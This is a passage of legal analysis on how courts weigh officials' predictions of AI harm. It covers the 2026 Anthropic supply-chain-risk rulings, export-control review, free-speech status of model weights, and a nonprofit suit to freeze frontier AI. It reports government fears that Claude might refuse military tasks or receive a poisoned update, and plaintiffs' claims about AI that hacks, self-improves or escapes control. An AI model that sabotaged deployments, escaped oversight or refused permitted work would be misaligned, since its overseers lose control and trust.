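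Elliott (2021), in *Retiring “No Look” Judicial Review in Agency Cases Involving Science*, argues that the third reason was a passing remark that the Court did not need and the parties had not argued. Three years earlier, in the benzene case, the justices had applied the ordinary standard to science that was just as unsettled. Lower courts have since turned the remark into a doctrine. In the worst cases, Elliott says, they quote it and approve whatever the agency did without answering the challenger's arguments. He adds that this encourages agencies to present political decisions as scientific ones. The permanent site the Commission was counting on still did not exist almost 40 years later, largely because of local opposition, and expertise in geology does not help much in predicting what people will do.

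Elliott isn't a neutral observer, because he once clerked for Judge David Bazelon, who joined the lower-court ruling that the Supreme Court reversed. But he seems right about the opinion, since O'Connor's first two reasons would probably have been enough to decide the case. He is less convincing when he says that courts should review decisions at the frontiers of science more closely than other decisions. When the evidence is thin, officials' policy preferences do have more influence on the result, and a judge can usefully ask them to admit it. But closer review won't make her better than they are at predicting what will happen.

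More recent cases confirm that courts may uphold an agency's prediction even when its data are thin. In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Federal Communications Commission had relaxed its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcasters in the same local market. It predicted that the change was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities, although its data were poor. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the change, noting that the Commission had acknowledged the gaps and repeatedly asked the public for better data, and that nobody had sent contrary evidence. The justices also said that agencies have no general duty to commission their own studies.

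*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The federal board that approved it had written a report of about 3,600 pages on its environmental effects. A lower court ruled that the report should have said more about the oil wells and refineries the railway would serve. The Supreme Court reversed and told judges not to micromanage agencies that stay within "a broad zone of reasonableness". The justices were interpreting an environmental law that requires agencies only to study the effects of a project, so the ruling doesn't apply directly to an order that takes a product off the market. Still, judges will probably treat it as a general warning against looking for faults in a careful forecast.

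These cases give less support to an unexplained forecast than they first appear to. The nuclear regulators and the FCC both stated the weaknesses in their own evidence, and the railway board had produced thousands of pages of analysis. All three had let outsiders comment first. The agency that lost, in *State Farm*, had missed an obvious alternative and an obvious objection. A court applying these cases could therefore uphold an AI restriction based on a rough estimate of what criminals will do, but it would have much more trouble doing so if the agency had not asked whether other models on sale could do the same things as the restricted one.

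### National security

Courts defer more to officials' predictions when the feared harm comes from terrorists or foreign governments. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American activists wanted to teach two groups on the government's terrorist list how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. A federal statute made this a crime. The government predicted that even peaceful training would free the groups' resources for violence and make them look respectable. Six justices accepted this prediction. Roberts wrote that the government did not have to "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" before a court gave weight to its conclusions. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote in dissent that the government had offered almost no evidence that this sort of teaching leads to violence.

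*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is closer to the AI disputes. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because the Chinese government might get data on about 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that there was no proof this had happened. The Court unanimously upheld the law. Chinese companies have to cooperate with their government's intelligence work, and China had a record of collecting data on Americans, so the justices thought the risk was a reasonable inference even if China had never used TikTok in this way.

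Under these cases, the government would not have to prove that a Chinese agency had already used Fable 5. But Congress had reviewed both forecasts. Lawmakers had made a formal finding about support for terrorist groups, and officials had negotiated with TikTok's owner for years before Congress acted. A letter signed by one cabinet secretary has been checked much less. In both cases the government also named a specific danger and gave some evidence for it, which it reportedly did not do in the June letter.

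### Two courts on the Pentagon's forecast

In 2026 two courts considered how far to defer to an official prediction about an AI company. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. The formal decisions followed on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic sued in California over one and in Washington over the other.

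Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a very thin record. The whole rationale was a four-page memo dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision. Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo, though Pentagon regulations required the risk assessment to come from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael predicted that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

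That prediction assumed that the company could still access the model once the Pentagon was running it. Anthropic gave evidence that it couldn't, and the government did not dispute this. By 24 March Michael had stopped claiming that Anthropic could switch Claude off and was warning about future versions instead. The government's lawyers later said the company might supply a secretly "poisoned" update. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and nobody had explained why the tests would miss a poisoned one. The government also conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect, which left only officials' loss of trust in Anthropic to support the prediction.

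The government asked for the "most deferential" review, a phrase from *Baltimore Gas*, because it was making a prediction in its own field. Judge Lin found no stated basis for suspecting sabotage, even with maximum deference. She also thought the government's reasons were probably a pretext. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael had emailed the company to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, which is a separate constitutional claim.

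A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for a 2–1 majority, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

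The difference comes partly from the statutes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the California case covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The statute in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority held that a supplier can manipulate a product without any bad motive. What the statute meant was a question of law, which the judges had to decide for themselves after *Loper Bright*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, and that a contractor who refused the secretary's terms would now risk being called a national security threat.

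The two courts were therefore reviewing different forecasts. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly sabotage its own product. Katsas asked whether Claude might refuse to do something the military needed, which is much more likely and requires no malice. The government made its case far easier to prove by choosing the milder forecast. Parties often do this in disputes about predictions, and a judge should check that the milder forecast still justifies the same measure. If the worry is only that Claude may refuse some tasks, the Pentagon could stop buying it, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the change. The government told Lin that this would not address subcontractors' use of Claude, but she noted that Michael had not mentioned subcontractors in his memo.

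The majority's evidence also has weak points. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied on past refusals that Anthropic had since corrected. In the incident the government repeatedly cited in California, the refusals came from a commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, not from the version made for national security users. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large AI model, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic's. The better explanation is that only Anthropic had refused the contract term.

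Even so, the deference in the Washington ruling is easier to defend than it would be in a case about a model's release. A buyer may choose what it puts in its own weapons, and it needs little proof to stop using a product it finds unreliable. The designation went further because it also bound the Pentagon's contractors, but it did not stop the public from using Claude. A release ban would interfere with other people's choices, so the ruling gives only limited support for deferring to a forecast used to justify one.

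On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the panel upheld remains in force, and Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other one. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what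 else might count as a risk.

### Why most of this does not apply to export controls

A company fighting an order like the one in June could not use most of the case law above. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress exempted the "functions exercised" under the Act from nearly all of the APA. The exemption, at 50 U.S.C. 4821, covers the duty to give notice and take comments before making a rule, and the whole chapter on judicial review, including the ban on arbitrary and capricious action. A judge therefore can't set aside an export order under the APA even if officials ignored an alternative or failed to explain a forecast. Congress left the Freedom of Information Act in place, but agencies can withhold much under it.

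A company has two main ways left to challenge the order itself. One is to claim that the order violates the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or denying a fair procedure. Courts assume that Congress did not mean to bar constitutional claims unless it said so very clearly. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, read a similar exemption in an earlier export law as allowing them.

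The company can also claim that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond their legal powers, but this is much harder than an ordinary legal challenge. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that such a claim succeeds only if the agency went entirely outside its powers and broke a specific prohibition in a statute. The D.C. Circuit had taken a similar approach to export controls in 2022. The Commerce Department had blacklisted Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, over alleged forced labour, and Changji Esquel argued that the Act did not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. The judges refused to suspend the listing because Changji Esquel had not shown a clear violation.

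This matters for the June order because the strongest objections to it were legal. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge who thought that using Fable 5 over the internet was not an "export" would have to rule against the government. Under the *ultra vires* test, she might have to leave the order in place even if she thought the government's reading was wrong, because the mistake was not obvious enough. BIS's earlier advice doesn't help challengers much either, since it isn't a prohibition by Congress. The exemption therefore brings back something like *Chevron* deference, and possibly a form more generous to the government.

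A lawyer could argue that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" the Act, so an order the Act does not authorise falls outside it. Lawfare made a comparable argument about a bar on court review in one of the Pentagon's procurement statutes, which covers action "under such authority", and thought Anthropic had several ways around that bar. But every company that sues says the agency went beyond the law, so the exemption would have little effect if that claim were enough to escape it.

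A company could also ignore the order and raise its objections as a defence if the government prosecuted. Executives are unlikely to try this, because a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. In practice, courts will almost never review the forecast behind an export order against an AI model, however weak that forecast is.

### Testing the case for deference

The best argument for deferring to officials is that they know more than judges, answer to voters, and have to act quickly, and that a judge's mistake could be disastrous. If all of this is true, a judge who overrules a forecast will probably make things worse.

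On the first premise, officials often do know more than judges. The NSA has studied foreign intelligence services for decades and probably knows better than any judge whether one of them would want Fable 5. But expertise justifies deference only if the experts did the analysis. When the head of BIS defended the June order to Congress, he did not say what CAISI had found beforehand. In the Pentagon's case, the assessment came from the wrong office, and nothing in it described how Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. A judge who defers to such a decision is relying on knowledge that the agency may have but has not shown it used. Agencies also have more expertise on some steps between capability and harm than on others. CAISI's measurement of a model's hacking ability deserves a lot of weight, but its guess about how many criminals will try an attack next year deserves much less.

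Accountability is a good reason to leave value choices to elected governments. Voters who think the president is too nervous about AI can elect someone else, but they can't vote out a federal judge. Accountability doesn't justify deference on facts, because an election can't settle whether a claim about a jailbreak is true. It also depends on voters knowing why the government acted, and after the June order, most of the explanation came from anonymous officials. A judge who requires a written reason makes officials more accountable, since voters can read it too.

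Speed matters most in the first hours, and officials should not have to wait for a hearing if a jailbreak may be letting criminals attack hospitals. That urgency justifies letting an order take effect at once, but a judge can allow that and still examine the order properly later. Courts can also act quickly. Anthropic sued in California on 9 March and won a preliminary injunction on 26 March, after 17 days, one day less than the June order lasted. In Washington, however, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April and then took until late September to decide whether it was lawful.

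The last premise influenced that refusal most. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war. That comparison easily favours the government, and it would do so in nearly every case, because officials can always describe the possible harm as larger than a company's losses. The comparison needs some estimate of how likely the harm is, which a judge can't get if officials gave no reasons. It also leaves out customers, who in a case about a public release may include the hospitals that the government wants to protect.

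A judge can often limit the harm from her mistakes by sending a decision back for better reasons and leaving it in force in the meantime. In the hospital example, two more weeks of restriction cost about $3.8 million. That is a modest price for finding out whether officials can answer an obvious objection, although the developer has to pay it even if they can't.

The case for deference is strongest when officials have used their expertise and explained their conclusions. Without a record, a judge cannot tell whether the officials are experts making a difficult prediction or politicians punishing a company they dislike.

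### Making officials earn it

Courts could defer to officials who state their assumptions, say how uncertain they are, and answer the best evidence against their forecasts. This would be a middle position between approving every forecast and having judges make their own. Elliott proposes a similar approach for science generally, in which courts would check that the agency considered the issue in depth, explained its reasoning, had decent support in existing science, and recorded the basis for its decision so that it could reconsider if the science changed.

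Suppose officials restrict the hospital model because they put the chance of an attack at 1.35%. They explain that they expect an attack to beat the hospital's defences 20% of the time, rather than the 10% other experts estimate, because of recent attacks on similar hospitals. The judge should accept their figure, because she can't tell which is right and no test before release could settle the question. Now suppose the developer had given officials evidence that three other models on sale give attackers the same help, and the officials never replied. The judge should send the decision back, because someone could have checked this claim in a few days, and if it is true the restriction prevents almost nothing.

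This also limits the harm from judges who know little about AI. Lin did not need to understand how a company might poison a model to notice that the government's story had changed between 17 and 24 March. Usually, a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave at the time. This rule, which Bolinder traces to the *Chenery* cases of the 1940s, prevents government lawyers from inventing a better forecast once the lawsuit starts.

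The main objection to having courts scrutinize these predictions is that it would delay urgent action. Officials who expect a lawsuit may spend the first day writing for a judge instead of dealing with the danger. They may also hesitate to act on a good but incomplete report. Agencies that judges have overruled tend to write longer explanations, which is partly why a report on an 88-mile railway ran to 3,600 pages. A detailed account of a jailbreak would also help the people officials are trying to stop.

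These burdens are real, but officials can keep them small. For an order that lasts two weeks, a page or two should be enough to state the feared harm, the evidence for it, the main doubt, and why a narrower measure would not work. An official who can't write that much probably doesn't have a good reason yet. If the government wants to keep the restriction, the *Chenery* rule allows it to make a new decision with fuller reasons, which a judge can then examine. The judge should also avoid asking for more detail than the decision needs. Bolinder is right that a judge can easily use a demand for reasons to impose her own policy.

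A more serious weakness is that officials could learn to write what courts look for without thinking any harder. Every order might come with a list of assumptions and a sentence admitting uncertainty, much like the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. A judge can catch some of this by checking whether the reasons address the particular model and the evidence against them, but she won't catch all of it.

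Judges could not adopt this approach to export controls on their own, because Congress has exempted those controls from ordinary judicial review. Congress could keep the exemption for the first 30 days of an order and allow ordinary review after that. Officials could still stop a dangerous model the same day. The June order lasted 18 days, so it would still have escaped ordinary review, but officials could not have kept it in force "until further notice" without eventually defending the forecast to a judge.

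## Whether blocking a release restrains speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". If releasing a model counts as speech, officials need a much stronger justification for blocking it, and judges have less reason to defer to them. Whether it counts matters most for export controls, which Congress has exempted from most ordinary judicial review. For a developer in Anthropic's position in June 2026, a free-speech claim may be the only way to get a judge to examine the prediction of harm.

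How much the government must show depends on what the court thinks the order restricts. The table applies the main tests to the hospital forecast, using the higher estimate of 1.35%.

| What the court thinks the order restricts | What the government must show | Is the hospital forecast enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A reasonable basis | Probably |
| Speech, regardless of its content ("intermediate scrutiny") | An important interest, and an order that doesn't restrict much more speech than it needs to | Possibly, if the order is narrow |
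| Speech, because of its content ("strict scrutiny") | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored order | Probably not for a complete ban |
| Publication, before it happens ("prior restraint") | Near-certain, immediate and grave harm | No |

A prior restraint is a government order that stops expression before it occurs, rather than a penalty afterwards. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. If the government blocks a book's publication, the public can't read the book and judge whether it is dangerous, as it could if the government instead prosecuted someone for publishing it.

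The Supreme Court has never decided whether an AI model or its output is speech, and it may avoid the question for years. In the TikTok case, the justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny.

### What might count as speech

A developer that releases a model may be sharing source code, weights, or only the model's answers, and it has also made choices about how the model behaves. Users have an interest in reading the answers, and researchers may want to publish how the model works. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) considers most of these separately. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the project, which MIRI describes as a starting point because constitutional law is outside the organization's expertise.

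In the 1990s, anyone who wanted to put strong encryption software on the internet needed an export licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, challenged this rule so that he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The trial judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. According to Lawfare, she said the same of object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed about Snuffle's source code, because programmers use such code to explain ideas to each other, but it stressed that not all software is expressive. The full court withdrew the panel's opinion in order to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules and the rehearing never took place, so the opinion in *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

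In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs online for his course. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider what a program can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid. The decision is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

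Mark infers from these cases that the code for training and running a model is probably protected, since engineers read and discuss it. A Third Circuit ruling five months after his paper made this less certain. Defense Distributed publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer, and New Jersey had made it a crime to give such files to people without a manufacturer's licence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), a unanimous panel ruled against the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that code can be speech but said the company had not offered enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

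Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to choose between the two approaches. Under *Junger*, a restriction on publishing source code gets First Amendment review, and the government has to justify it. In the Third Circuit, a court may dismiss the case before the government has to justify anything. A developer whose code does something dangerous would therefore do better to sue in Ohio, where *Junger* applies, than in New Jersey, which is in the Third Circuit.

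Weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech. Mark thinks they resemble object code, because they instruct a machine and nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, similarly argue that people don't use weights to communicate, so publishing them is conduct. But EFF, a digital rights group that fought the encryption controls, argued in June 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as restricting encryption did, though it conceded that models raise new questions.

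Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, gives a fuller argument for protecting model weights as speech. He says weights are data rather than instructions, and that they represent a body of human writing the developer selected. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read them directly, because nobody can read the raw data of a digital photograph either. He adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts.

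The comparison with a photograph is only partly convincing, because a photographer chooses the picture that the file will show, while nobody has chosen most of what a model will write. Paradis is more persuasive about viewpoint. If the government banned a model because its makers had trained it on Fox News, that would be censorship whatever we call the weights. But banning a model because it can break into hospital networks doesn't target anyone's viewpoint.

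Model outputs look most like speech, but scholars disagree about whose speech they are. Salib (2024) surveys theories that the speech belongs to the programmers or even to the AI, but argues that outputs are not protected speech. Mark expects courts to treat them as the user's own speech, amplified by a tool. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her son killed himself, and the company claimed First Amendment protection. A federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead, writing that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

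Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, thinks the judge should have started with the reader's rights. He works for TechFreedom, a think tank that generally opposes such regulation. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which Americans had to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court based its decision on the rights of the American who wanted to read the propaganda, not those of the Chinese publisher. Mark also finds this argument the most compelling, but he points out that something that makes a sound, such as a falling tree, doesn't become a speaker because somebody hears it.

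Barthold seems right about ordinary answers, since a clear explanation of tax law is just as useful to a reader even if a model wrote it. But people increasingly use models to take actions. If an AI agent sends commands that break into a hospital's network, nobody is reading those commands for information, and the government can treat the break-in as conduct.

Barthold also argues that a developer exercises editorial control, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects training data and decides what the model will refuse to do. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they choose which posts to show. But Mark says that developing a language model is "not an expressive endeavor". Each is right about part of the process. A company makes an editorial choice when it decides how its model discusses abortion, but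 hacking skill that emerges from training doesn't express anything.

Conditions placed on a release can also restrict speech. The speechmap blog post *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* uses that phrase for the classifiers that Anthropic negotiated with officials before Fable 5 came back. Officials who require a filter are deciding which requests the model may answer. A court could find that harder to accept than a short delay of the whole model.

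Published research has the clearest claim to protection as speech. An article on how to train a model is speech, even if it is useful to a hostile government. Mark says that officials who classified private AI research and enforced the classification would impose a classic prior restraint, which a court would allow only on hard evidence. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI causing destruction. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that models can break into a real company, but not that publishing a particular article would lead to such an attack.

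### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

On 13 June 1971, the *New York Times* began publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop publication, predicting that it would damage national security. On 30 June, the Supreme Court ruled for the *Times* and the *Washington Post* by six votes to three.

The joint opinion, only a few paragraphs long, says that the government had not met its "heavy burden". All nine justices also wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with officials that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he could not say it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Lawyers often quote this phrase as the Court's rule, though only one other justice joined his opinion. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would inevitably and immediately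 do something like endanger a troopship at sea. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would not have allowed an injunction whatever the evidence.

Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, would have deferred almost completely to the executive branch. He thought a judge should check that the dispute really concerned foreign affairs and that the head of the department had personally decided disclosure would do irreparable harm, but should not reconsider that prediction. His side lost, so officials get much less deference on national security than usual when they try to stop a newspaper from publishing.

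The government did better eight years later in *United States v. Progressive*. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb functions, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish his article. Unlike in 1971, officials could rely on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, that expressly allowed injunctions against disclosing nuclear secrets.

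In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren forbade the magazine to publish the technical parts. He accepted that the article was not a set of building instructions and that a country would still need great resources to make the bomb, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the magazine's rights, while the result of wrongly allowing it could be nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights. This reasoning is close to the maximin rule, and it led him to act on a merely possible harm, although he said the government had met Stewart's test.

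The injunction lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's nuclear weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as an amateur, also set out much of the secret in a letter to a senator. The *Madison Press Connection* published the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's article that autumn. No appeals court ruled on the injunction.

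An injunction binds the people it names and those working with them, so it can't stop strangers from working out a secret for themselves. Judge Warren's comparison depended on the magazine being the only likely source. He gave too little weight to whether the harm would have happened anyway, the last link in the hospital example.

The lesson applies only partly to AI, because another company may need months and a great deal of money to match a frontier model, while Hansen needed a library and a typewriter. A restraint on publishing weights could therefore delay access longer than the restraint on Morland's article did. Officials should still ask who else is likely to release a similar model and when, since open-weight developers have recently been only four to seven months behind the frontier.

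### Censoring films and reserving parks

Some governments require permission for a whole class of expression instead of asking a court to stop a single article. Maryland used to require cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film without submitting it and was convicted, even though the state admitted the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction and said a censorship scheme needs three safeguards.

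A censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove that the Constitution doesn't protect it. The censor can hold the film back only for a short, specified time before the court rules, and the court must reach a final decision promptly. Maryland instead left it to the exhibitor to appeal, and in one earlier case clearing a film had taken six months. The justices feared that exhibitors would often give up rather than sue, so the censor's decision would be final.

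Later cases relaxed these rules for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sex shops and adult cinemas, three justices thought the city did not have to initiate the court case, because an applicant whose whole business depended on a licence would have a good reason to sue. An AI developer with billions in sales at stake has a similar incentive, although it may fear angering officials who will review its next model.

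In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that *Freedman* didn't apply. Chicago required a permit for any park event with more than 50 people, and campaigners for legal marijuana challenged the requirement after officials refused some of their applications. The city could refuse a permit only on 13 listed grounds, such as a clash with another booking or unpaid damage from an earlier event. Officials had to decide within 28 days and give their reasons, and applicants could appeal and then go to court. The justices unanimously upheld the scheme because none of the grounds depended on what anyone planned to say. They added that even a neutral scheme needs standards clear enough to guide officials and let a court check their decisions.

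### One hosted model and one open model

Suppose Congress required CAISI's approval for any model that can take over a particular simulated network without help, and the developer of the hospital model wanted to offer it as a hosted service. Customers would never see the weights or source code, as Harvard Law Review notes of Fable 5. The speech claim would therefore rest on the outputs, the developer's design choices and the users' right to read the answers.

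A judge could reasonably apply *Thomas*, because CAISI would be measuring what the model does to a computer network, and the result wouldn't depend on the model's opinions. The judge would probably uphold the law if it gave clear criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal to a court. But if CAISI could also refuse a model because it explains how to make a virus, the decision would depend on what the model tells people. *Freedman* would then fit better, and officials would have to go to court themselves and prove their case quickly. Mark expects real safety reviews to involve both kinds of test, so Congress would be wise to separate them.

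The American reviews of June 2026 would do badly under either case. Officials published no criteria and set no end date for the GPT-5.6 preview or the order against Fable 5, and they didn't go to court to justify either one.

Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the Fable 5 order, also argued that the model and its outputs were "informational materials". Congress protects such materials from economic sanctions, but the export-control statute Lutnick used has no such protection. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

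Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that may help someone design a dangerous virus, and officials refuse. If the judge agrees with Mark that weights are not speech, the refusal may restrict only conduct, in which case neither *Freedman* nor *Thomas* applies. If she agrees with Paradis, officials are stopping a publication because of the information people could get from it. They would then have to provide *Freedman*'s safeguards and, for a permanent ban, perhaps show the near-certainty that Stewart demanded. For the same danger, a forecast of 1% could therefore be enough, or officials could need something close to 100%, depending on how the judge classifies the refusal.

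Mark thinks a forecast of AI-assisted biological weapons could survive strict scrutiny because the Supreme Court accepted an uncertain forecast about terrorism in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. But that case concerned people who wanted to work directly with terrorist groups. The Court said it was not suggesting that the government could restrict independent speech, even speech that helps such groups. A developer that publishes weights for everyone is much more like an independent speaker.

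Treating weights as conduct is also problematic, because people download a model partly to read its output. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, even though paper and ink are not speech. A ban on releasing weights could similarly restrict speech by taking away a tool for producing it.

Intermediate scrutiny seems to fit both releases best when officials are acting on a measured capability and not on the model's views. Officials would have to produce real evidence and avoid restricting much more speech than necessary, but they wouldn't have to prove that disaster was certain. They could defend a ban on publishing the weights more easily if the developer could still offer hosted access, because users could then read most of the same answers and researchers could still publish their papers. To block the hosted model, they would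 have to explain why checking customers' accounts or blocking attack commands wouldn't be enough.

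## When a court is asked to stop a release itself

In the disputes described so far, officials restricted something and a judge reviewed their decision. But even when officials have done nothing, private parties can ask a judge to stop a company from releasing or even developing a model. The judge then has no official forecast to defer to and must decide whether the plaintiffs' forecast is good enough to act on.

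### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. The nonprofits are Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want a judge to forbid the companies from developing or deploying any AI system more capable than their best one on the day of filing. They also want to stop AI systems from independently carrying out or directing research on more capable systems.

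The requested freeze would go further than any US government order of 2026, because it would cover models that are still only planned. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, said the freeze should last until the technology "is under control" and the public has a say in its future, according to a press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*.

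The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice that breaks another law usually counts as "unlawful" under this one. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful. Two are forms of research: letting AI systems improve themselves, and trying to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

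The groups also say the companies are creating a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A factory that fouls a town's air is a traditional example. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the groups cite a California law that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

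Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the companies. The plaintiffs cite incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face and quote executives who have warned of catastrophe. According to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, they also rely on employees who resigned in protest, including David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety official.

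Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. As of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling, and no defendant had filed a response.

### Whether the groups may sue

A plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake in the case, which she usually has because the defendant has injured her or is about to. In federal court, a prediction of harm is a weak basis for standing. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that officials would intercept their calls to contacts abroad. Five justices held that the injury had to be "certainly impending" and that the plaintiffs were relying on a long chain of possibilities. Some plaintiffs had paid to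 fly abroad and talk in person, but the majority said they could not create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical danger.

Federal judges have accepted very small risks as grounds to sue when statistics support them. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule gave each person roughly a 1 in 200,000 lifetime chance of non-fatal skin cancer. The NRDC had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably develop it.

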